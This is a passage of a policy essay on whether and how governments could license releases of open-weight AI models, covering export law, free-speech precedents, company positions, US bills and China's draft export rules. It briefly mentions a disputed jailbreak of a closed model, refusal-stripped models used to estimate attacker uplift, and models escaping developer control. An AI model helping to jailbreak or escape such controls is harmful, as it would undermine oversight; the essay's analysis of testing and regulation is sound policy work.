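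The third problem is finding testers. At SecureBio's pace of 18 days per model, one biology team working without a break could assess about 20 models a year, not counting any adversarial fine-tuning. Good tests also need people who have done dangerous laboratory work or broken into real networks, and companies can usually pay them more than governments do. Britain has started to build capacity with a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will have £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. If such a lab judged open-weight models, their developers could object that it depended on their competitors for funding.

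Skilled testers also need access to the models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before it launched. Without the newest closed models, testers outside the US can predict less accurately what open models will be able to do in six months.

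### Whether closed models should face the same test

There is a strong case for testing closed models in the same way. They are usually more capable, people jailbreak them, and someone could steal their weights. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker might get from the ordinary version by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Testing only open models would also favour companies that sell closed ones. Anthropic's proposal covers both, which avoids the suspicion of favouritism.

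The usual reply is that a developer can correct a model after release only if the model is closed, and SecureBio's work supports this. OpenAI could have replaced the faulty version of GPT-6.2 Astra even after launch, but if it had released the weights, it could not have replaced the copies people had downloaded.

Developers can change a closed model after it is tested, so its test result also goes out of date. SecureBio now repeats its refusal test regularly, and in early November 2026 the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A similar change could make the model refuse fewer dangerous prompts. The authority would therefore have to retest closed models from time to time, whereas an open model's published weights stay the same and only the methods of attack improve.

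Both objections still allow the authority to use the same measurements for open and closed models and apply different rules to the results. A closed model with dangerous abilities could operate under a licence that requires classifiers, monitoring and strong protection against theft, and the authority could suspend the licence if those failed. For an open model, the authority would have to rule on the fine-tuned version, because it could not reverse its decision after release. Developers could reduce the risk of a mistake by first offering the model through their own servers, as Moonshot did for 11 days with Kimi K3 and Mistral did for 23 days with Large 4. A longer period would give testers time to finish and let the developer fix problems that early users found, but it would not reveal what attackers could do by altering the weights.

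## American law and the interests of Meta and other US companies

A licensing authority needs the legal power to stop a release as well as the means to test a model. As of December 2026, Congress had passed no AI-specific law giving a federal agency that power. To act within days of an attack, an administration would have to adapt an older law, most likely export control law, which the Commerce Department had used in June against two of Anthropic's closed models. That law is harder to apply to open weights, because export rules exclude published information and a court might treat publication as protected speech.

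### Published information and the AI Diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what people may send out of the country, including software and technical knowledge. Section 734.7 excludes anything "published", meaning available to the public with no restriction on sharing it further. This covers weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face, so the export rules stop applying once a developer has posted them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

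Commerce wrote this exclusion and can narrow it, as it did in 2020 for ready-to-print gun files. Those files remain under export control even when someone posts them online. A similar exception could cover the weights of models above a set threshold. Sanctions law is less flexible. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings with foreign adversaries, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials". If courts ruled that weights are informational materials, only Congress could remove the protection.

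In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule did not cover published weights, because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models no more powerful than the best open ones, an early form of relative threshold. As a result, a developer might need a licence to put a model on a server in India but not to publish its weights for anyone to download.

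The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The control list therefore lost its entry for weights, and BIS would have to write a new entry before it could control weights as a class.

### Whether weights are speech

Two cases from the 1990s are the closest precedents. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him, two to one. The judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. The system set no firm deadline for a decision and gave applicants no proper route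 to a court.

The ruling has little formal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, the government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final answer.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought the other case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what code does as well as what it expresses, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rule was valid. A year later, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

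Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than Bernstein's program. He wrote his code for other people to read, whereas weights are produced by a training process and nobody can read them as an argument. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that models exist to produce language. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) concludes that the question is open but that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections.

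The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 case on film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof. A law licensing the release of weights could meet those conditions by giving the authority perhaps six weeks to decide and requiring it to seek a court order if it wanted to block a release. Officials would lose some control, but a court might strike down a law without these features the first time it was challenged.

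Judges may also be more willing to restrain publication when many lives are at stake. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material. After an attack, a judge would take the danger of a new release more seriously, but the government would still have to show that the particular model added to that danger.

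### The order of 12 June 2026

The administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, and the company did not agree, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

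The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had jailbroken Fable in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Commerce published no standard that outsiders could use to judge between these accounts.

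Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires, and BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review found the legal support for this letter weak. Commerce cited a section on military-intelligence use by parties from certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered all foreign nationals and named no such use. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

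A more basic question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country, but the rule requires a "release" of the technology. Fable's users receive answers and never see the weights. BIS had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. As Rozenshtein noted, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because export law did not traditionally cover remote use.

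A small company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in a Washington court on 23 June. The government lifted it a week later, apparently before any court had ruled. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the restrictions ended on 30 June and both models returned on 1 July. By then the administration had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*).

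Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order drove foreign customers towards open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that no border could cut off. The Japanese company Sakana made a similar pitch for its own model. Since Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, the order can explain at most the release date and the advertising. But a foreign bank that lost access to Fable overnight had a new reason to want weights on its own machines, and a release limit on American companies would leave the bank to get those weights from China.

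### Whether the same power could stop a publication

An export control on weights would avoid the main weakness of the June order. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself, and posting them on a public website plainly sends them abroad. Commerce could write to an American developer that had announced an open-weight model and require a licence before any foreign person received the files. An ordinary public download page cannot separate foreigners from Americans, so this requirement would in practice ban publication.

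The developer would probably cite section 734.7, which places published weights outside the regulations and does not require an owner to ask permission before publishing. Commerce would say that the weights were still private when its letter arrived, so the first upload was an unlicensed export. Both readings are plausible, and no court has ruled on model weights. BIS could improve its position by amending the section, as it did for gun files, and could do so quickly through an emergency rule.

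The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Weights resemble object code because computers use them and people can't read them. If a court accepted the comparison, a developer could give weights to a foreign engineer in California without a licence, but sending the files to a server in Singapore would still be an export. The order could therefore still cover public posting.

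Such an order would probably delay an American release for several weeks. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and few large companies would defy a national-security letter by releasing a model while their lawyers were still contesting it. A permanent system of such letters would be much easier to challenge, because the letters lack the deadlines and court review that the free-speech cases require.

The order must also reach the developer before it uploads the weights. In June Anthropic controlled the models and could switch them off late on a Friday. For open weights, officials would need to know about the release in advance. They would have had 11 days' notice of Kimi K3, but the letter would have had little power over Moonshot, a Chinese company. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that these controls can still work after publication,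 but only at the right chokepoints.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta has been publishing large models for longer than any other American company. After the LLaMA leak, it released Llama 2 openly in July 2023, and a year later it published a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained that model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, the training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave two commercial reasons at the time: selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost it little, and he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed platform as it had depended on Apple's phones.

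Mark Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026, Meta launched its strongest model, Muse Spark, and kept the weights private. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) described Spark as a paid model, which weakens the argument that Meta has nothing to sell.

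Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled it from the larger Muse model and released it under Apache 2.0. Meta had attached its own conditions to the older Llama licences. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called those licences "janky" and welcomed the change as a step up. Meta also promised to open the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It had launched that model with closed weights five days earlier.

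Zuckerberg explained the decision in a 14-page letter. His main argument, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, is that spreading powerful AI widely creates economic opportunity and keeps governments and companies from gathering too much power. He also argued for American open models on grounds of national competition. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he complained that American restrictions help foreign labs. In *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026), the consultant Nick Patience sees the releases differently, as a way for Meta to get its AI onto hardware it does not control.

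These reasons don't all support the same policy. If Zuckerberg cares most about dispersing power, he should object to almost any limit on strong models. If he cares most about competing with Chinese developers, he could accept a limit that bound them too. And if Meta mainly wants its models on people's laptops, releases like Glimmer matter more to it than releases of frontier models.

A complete ban on publishing weights would hurt Meta the most. It could still sell Spark through its own servers, so the loss would be smaller than in 2024, when its whole model strategy depended on Llama. But it would lose the outside programmers who build tools around its models, and people who wanted a model on their own computers could still download Chinese ones. An article in Just Security makes the more general argument that ending American open-weight work would shift the world's users to Chinese models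 without slowing China down.

A licence would burden Meta less than its public position suggests. Meta planned to publish the weights of Spark 1.2 several weeks after first offering the model through its servers, and the automated part of a licence test would take about three to six weeks, so Meta might lose almost no time if the model passed. If it failed, Meta could not publish the weights, and the official finding that the model was dangerous could also hurt sales of the closed version. Meta already has some process for such decisions, since Patience reports that it announced a new independent board structure to oversee model releases. The same licence would be a much heavier burden for a start-up without lawyers or a testing team.

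A frontier-only limit would probably not cover Glimmer. Even if the model uses all 30 billion weights at each step, Meta would have needed about 56 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But Glimmer learned from a larger model, so a law that counted the larger model's compute might cover it. A frontier-only limit would mainly affect the release of Spark 1.2 and its successors. Meta would then have the most to gain from a relative threshold, which would let it publish any model that its Chinese competitors had already matched.

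### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, soon after the Fable shutdown. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the alarm in Silicon Valley to K3's near-frontier performance at a much lower price. Within days, reports emerged that parts of the administration wanted to restrict Chinese models. Officials were considering sanctioning Chinese labs, banning American companies from using the models, and making companies that hosted them legally liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

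The officials mainly complained that Chinese developers had distilled American models on a large scale, and Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Others made an economic case. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued that free Chinese models could destroy the investment needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that he could not also claim that the frontier remained valuable, because customers who valued it would keep paying for it. Neither complaint had much to do with mass killing, so a measure designed to address them would restrict a harmless Chinese translation model but not a dangerous American model.

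On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two leading closed-model companies were both wary of open weights. Sacks and other critics warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies support safety rules that keep smaller competitors out. On 24 July, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter against prohibiting open weights. OpenAI had signed it by 27 July.

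The signatories listed in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic. The first version had 77 signatories by PPC Land's count, and the total later passed 230. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They asked the US government to avoid premature restrictions, pay for shared computing and data, and address unlawful copying through targeted laws that don't restrict ordinary distillation.

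Many signatories would benefit financially from open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the machines, and software companies get cheaper models. DoorDash signed, and a congressional investigation later found that it had approved several families of Chinese models for its own operations. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell defence against hackers, so their signatures are some evidence that defenders want open models. But CrowdStrike later reported the Vapor Panda campaign, in which the hackers relied mostly on DeepSeek.

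Amodei answered on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, which it could do in secret, without publishing anything. He also feared that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He argued that open weights might make such attacks more likely, but that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, because law-abiding American businesses were unlikely to be the attackers.

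He proposed three other measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective, but thought Beijing might agree to testing for biological weapons risks because it was in China's interest too.

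Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly because he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where defences take years to develop. The letter's best examples come from software, so both sides could be right about the fields they had in mind.

Critics pointed to Anthropic's own interests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observed that Anthropic sells premium models to the American government and military, so its warnings about China are about which state has the capability, not strictly about safety. The Next Web saw a tension between Anthropic's position and its objection in June that shutting off Fable was pointless because other models could do the same things. The signatories were now saying much the same about open weights. Amodei can answer that he wants tests of whether a model adds anything to what others can already do, and that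 nobody had publicly tested Fable this way. But his proposal would also most burden the developers whose free models undercut Anthropic's.

Some outsiders took a middle position. A writer in Tech Policy Press called a ban a terrible idea but saw no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed giving large labs the protection from antitrust law that they want in order to cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after independent risk tests. The plan would produce more American open models, but it would bind only the labs that wanted the protection.

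### Bills and orders since the summer

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, which killed no one, showed how quickly members of Congress can propose a law. On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Passing such a bill takes much longer, and none of the proposals below appears to have become law by early December.

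| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill | Homeland Security | The system could cause "catastrophic harm" | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act, House | The federal government | The model is dangerous | Introduced in summer, under revision in November |
| Senate draft | The federal government | The model is unsafe | In negotiation in September |
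| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Circulating in October |

Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the first as bipartisan. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws and place a duty of care on developers (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). As described in news accounts, none of the four sets special rules for open weights. A power to halt a model's "deployment" works well when the model runs on a company's servers, but to cover open weights, legislators would have to say that publishing weights counts as deployment and that the authority can act before publication.

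Anthropic's draft bill is the most detailed public one. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would periodically assess frontier developers and their models, and would report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding it. Commerce could then ask a judge in Washington to suspend the model. Requiring a judge's order would provide some of the protections in the speech cases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

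The draft is poorly suited to open weights. The risk must be imminent, but someone may download weights today, fine-tune them next spring and attack a year later. A judge might well find that danger serious but not imminent. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A mass bombing planned with a model's help would not qualify, however many people it killed, although the former Boko Haram members described making bombs. Such an attack would create strong pressure to widen the list.

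Two Republican committee chairmen in the House published 12 recommendations on Chinese models on 20 November. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to keep these models out of federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and want a national effort to build American open-weight models. They did not ask for a ban on private use. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A release limit would require American legislators to reverse their efforts to get more weights published at home.

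In the latest executive action, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress was also considering chip provisions for the annual defence bill. These measures might slow the training of Chinese open models, but they do not restrict publishing them.

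Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author. They also report that her new version would override only state laws weaker than it. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to respond quickly to incidents. A Democratic bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. His executive order of 2 June asked developers to accept a voluntary 30-day review before release and, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, disclaimed any intention to license models.

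### Which positions an attack would change

The administration would probably act first and go furthest. In June it shut off two commercial models over a disputed jailbreak that had hurt nobody, with a letter that required no vote or consultation. It would have a much stronger reason to send such a letter after a massacre. If investigators found a Chinese model on the attackers' computers, sanctions and a ban on business use would be the obvious response, because officials were considering both in July. Amodei's objection to a ban on business use would still apply.

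Congress would probably take up an existing bill. The FRONTIER Act is the most likely candidate because its sponsor will be in the majority and only a short amendment would be needed to extend it to the publication of weights. In the autumn the parties disagreed mainly over state laws, and an attack would make it harder for either side to let that disagreement block a vote.

Of the companies, OpenAI could change its position most easily. It earns its money from closed models, shared Anthropic's wariness two days before the letter appeared, and has already tested one of its own open models against a simulated attacker. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have closed services to sell or host, and would lose little if only the strongest models needed a licence. They signed a letter against prohibition and "premature" restrictions, but after an attack they could say that a testing requirement was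 neither a prohibition nor premature.

Anthropic would have little reason to change its position, because it already wants mandatory tests and a power to block releases. Its opposition to a complete ban might weaken if investigators showed that the attack would have failed without an open-weight model. But its stated reason for opposing a ban on business use does not depend on whether an attack has occurred.

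Meta is harder to predict. It would almost certainly fight a complete ban, and the smaller companies on the list, many of which exist to host or adapt open models, would join it. But Meta has already reversed its policy twice in 2026, and Zuckerberg's 2025 promise to be careful would let him accept tests for Spark while defending Glimmer. If the attackers had used one of Meta's models, lawsuits and public anger might stop its frontier releases before any law did.

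All of this depends on whether investigators find that the attackers used an open or a closed model. If it was closed, the attack would strengthen the July letter's argument that closed systems are not safe by default, and Meta would use that argument. If it was open, mandatory testing of the most capable models is the measure most of the large companies could accept, because Anthropic has asked for it and the others' letter does not rule it out. The companies would then argue about how high to set the threshold for testing and whether American companies should wait for approval while Chinese developers do not. Meta and the start-ups would want the threshold set above the models they plan to publish.

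## China's open-weight developers and Beijing's export rules

American companies could more easily accept a release limit if their Chinese competitors faced one too, and only Beijing can impose that. In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry published draft export rules that cover the weights of the country's largest models. As drafted, the rules would allow almost every open release, but once adopted they would also give officials a ready way to stop one.

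### What developers gain and lose by publishing weights

Chinese AI companies entered the world market after OpenAI and with much less computing power. According to ChinaTalk, they won foreign users' trust by publishing their models' weights and architectures, which brought them worldwide adoption and recognition but reduced their revenue. Foreign customers also get a copy that no government can switch off, which Z.ai advertised after Washington's order against Anthropic in June.

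Outside programmers also do some of the developer's work by adapting the model to other languages and chips and writing tools that make its successor easier to adopt. Alibaba's Qwen is among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, according to Ding and Anderson, so programmers who choose it will find plenty of compatible software. Publishing the weights probably also helps a company that is short of chips, because foreign hosts can then serve foreign customers on their own hardware.

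Companies that host a developer's open-weight models take much of the money. Suppose it costs $1 to process a million tokens, and the developer charges $3 to recover what it spent on training. A hosting company that downloads the same weights can charge $1.20 and still profit, because it paid nothing for the training. The developer must then cut its price or lose the customer. It could write a licence that makes large hosts pay, or keep its best model closed, but either step would lose it some of the adoption it wanted.

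Alibaba loses less than other Chinese developers by keeping a model's weights private, because it can sell access to Qwen through its own large cloud business. Moonshot and Z.ai are younger companies that depend more on their models' reputation abroad. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Chinese developers increasingly look for foreign markets and that Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud. A ban on publishing weights would take away such companies' main advantage over richer American rivals, so they would probably lobby against it in Beijing, as Meta would in Washington.

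### The October draft

China's Commerce Ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, the ministry added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say over any sale.

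On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 items in AI, biomedicine and solar power to the country's export controls. Twenty-three of the items concern AI. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of these and require an export licence for the other 17.

The prohibited entries include AI that generates malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection. According to Akin's summary, this entry applies to technology that meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Other entries cover high-performance agents used in those settings and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law.

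The restricted entries range from memory chip design to translation software for China's minority languages. Three matter most for open weights: AI that helps people find software flaws, models trained on "important data", and the core technology of the strongest large models. That core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture, training methods and important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

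A large model falls under the core-technology entry if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export. Accounts differ on how these conditions combine. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, described the entry as covering models trained on important data that also have 2 trillion weights or a top-ten rank. On that reading, a developer could avoid the rule by keeping important data out of training.

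Jincheng Tongda & Neal, Akin and ChinaTalk each examined the draft's criteria in detail, and all three treat the thresholds as alternatives and important data as a separate matter. Bloomberg seems to have combined two entries. On the lawyers' reading, Kimi K3's size alone would bring it under the rule, whatever data Moonshot trained it on.

The important-data entry gives officials another way to bring a model under the export rules. China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that a model is exempt if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets further conditions, such as ensuring that the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion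 tokens. Outsiders can't check the share from the weights, so the developer and the ministry would have to settle any dispute themselves.

Few models would meet the numerical thresholds at first. ChinaTalk names Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 as the Chinese models above 2 trillion weights, but it expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai to exceed that number too. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

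A developer's obligations also depend on how its model reaches foreign users, as the ministry explained in answers to reporters that IT之家 reproduced in full. For a model above one of the thresholds, the proposed treatment is as follows.

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or other online service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the controls |
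| From weights on the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| From weights delivered to a foreign customer | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| From weights newly published for everyone | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| From weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry has not defined "lightweight" precisely, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to rely on the label. If they could rely on it, a developer might compress or distil a covered model and export the result without a licence.

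Some of the rules in the table seem backwards if the aim is to prevent a terrorist attack. A company needs an ordinary licence to give its weights to one identifiable hospital in Singapore, but it can get an automatic licence to publish the same weights to the whole world. The rules make more sense as protection against foreign takeovers of Chinese companies and their technology. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk interprets part of the new registration duty as writing that decision into export law. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, complains that a Chinese AI video company closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its entire team to the United States under pressure from American investment rules.

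The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but it would undermine a limit meant to prevent deadly attacks, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when competitors overtake it.

### Whether the draft would stop an open release

The first release of a model's weights probably falls under the rule, although developers could argue that publication itself puts the weights in the public domain and therefore outside it. The ministry exempts technology that is already public, but it separately offers automatic licences for making technology open source, which would have no purpose if a first publication needed no licence. OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다* (2026), a Korean analysis, also concludes that a new open release counts as an export, though the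 authorities let it through as soon as the company files.

The Chinese draft is stricter on this point than American export law. An American developer can argue that the exclusion for published information lets it publish a model without permission, while a Chinese developer with a covered model would have to ask for permission but would normally get it. The ministry says that open-source exports can "basically" go ahead as soon as the company reports them, which Global Times translates as allowing exports to proceed upon registration.

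Companies have had to register certain exports of listed technology since 16 October, although the ministry has not yet adopted the proposed restrictions. The requirement applies when they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or put it under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. They must give the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). A public release has no single recipient or price, but ChinaTalk noticed that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that imposed interim registration, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides which exports will need a licence.

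The duty has not stopped releases so far. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed both open-source releases and overseas licensing. Registration and release therefore took at most six days. The broadcaster had an incentive to make the process look easy, and it did not name the models. The episode shows that two leading developers thought it wise to register before publishing, but not how officials would treat an unusually strong model, since DeepSeek had none above 2 trillion weights.

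The consultation closed on 15 November, and Beijing appears not to have adopted a text by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), by the Korean law firm Yulchon and posted on 1 December, says the final scope will be decided after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the additions as proposals. Law firms sometimes publish such notes weeks after writing them, so these are weaker evidence than an official statement. For now, Chinese developers must register but have no new duty to obtain a licence.

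If Beijing adopts the draft unchanged, it will register almost every open release but block very few. The main exceptions will be releases covered by the prohibited entries, since the ministry offers automatic licences only for restricted technology. An open-weight model that can write and disguise malicious code well enough to attack a power grid might fall under the ban on malicious-code technology, but officials could read that entry as covering only software built for that purpose. Because developers don't know which reading will prevail, they have a reason to weaken their models' hacking ability before release. A model trained on core data would also fall under a prohibited entry, whatever its abilities.

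Beijing has considered going further. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others. World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流* (2026) reports that the limits might have covered both closed and open-weight models, and possibly only future models. The *Financial Times*'s own sources said officials were considering restricting foreign downloads of weights while still letting foreigners use the models online. United Daily News' *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制* (2026) reports that some companies replied that strict controls could slow Chinese AI and make it less competitive. The automatic licence in the October draft suggests that these companies largely got their way, though both July accounts rely on anonymous sources.

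The ministry could still use the adopted rule to limit future releases by withdrawing the automatic licence for open-source releases. Developers would then need approval for each model covered by the thresholds the ministry has already written, while anything already public would stay exempt. The United States has no comparable rule ready, but the ministry could probably act within days of an attack, since it put the registration duty into force on the day it announced it.

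Such a limit would still leave a gap, because an export rule does not forbid publication inside China. If Moonshot offered a model only to users in China, one of them could send the files abroad the same day. To prevent that, Beijing would have to ban public downloads at home too, or check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights and punish those who passed them on. In July, officials reportedly discussed criminal penalties for leaking core AI technology, but a developer that hands out thousands of copies would struggle to find out who leaked one.

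### The developers' own limits

Several Chinese developers have begun to hold back without waiting for the final rule. The most detailed commitment is DeepSeek's risk policy, dated December 2026. TechNode reports that it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek puts each model on one of three levels in each area:

- A model weaker than the strongest open-weight model may be published.
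- A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval.
- A model at the highest level, where its abilities reach the global frontier, may be published only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines.

DeepSeek's policy doesn't bind Moonshot, but it would have put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at the middle level for hacking. In the British and American hacking test in July, K3 beat the best open-weight model and stayed far behind the best American ones. The policy might have put K3 at a different level for biology.

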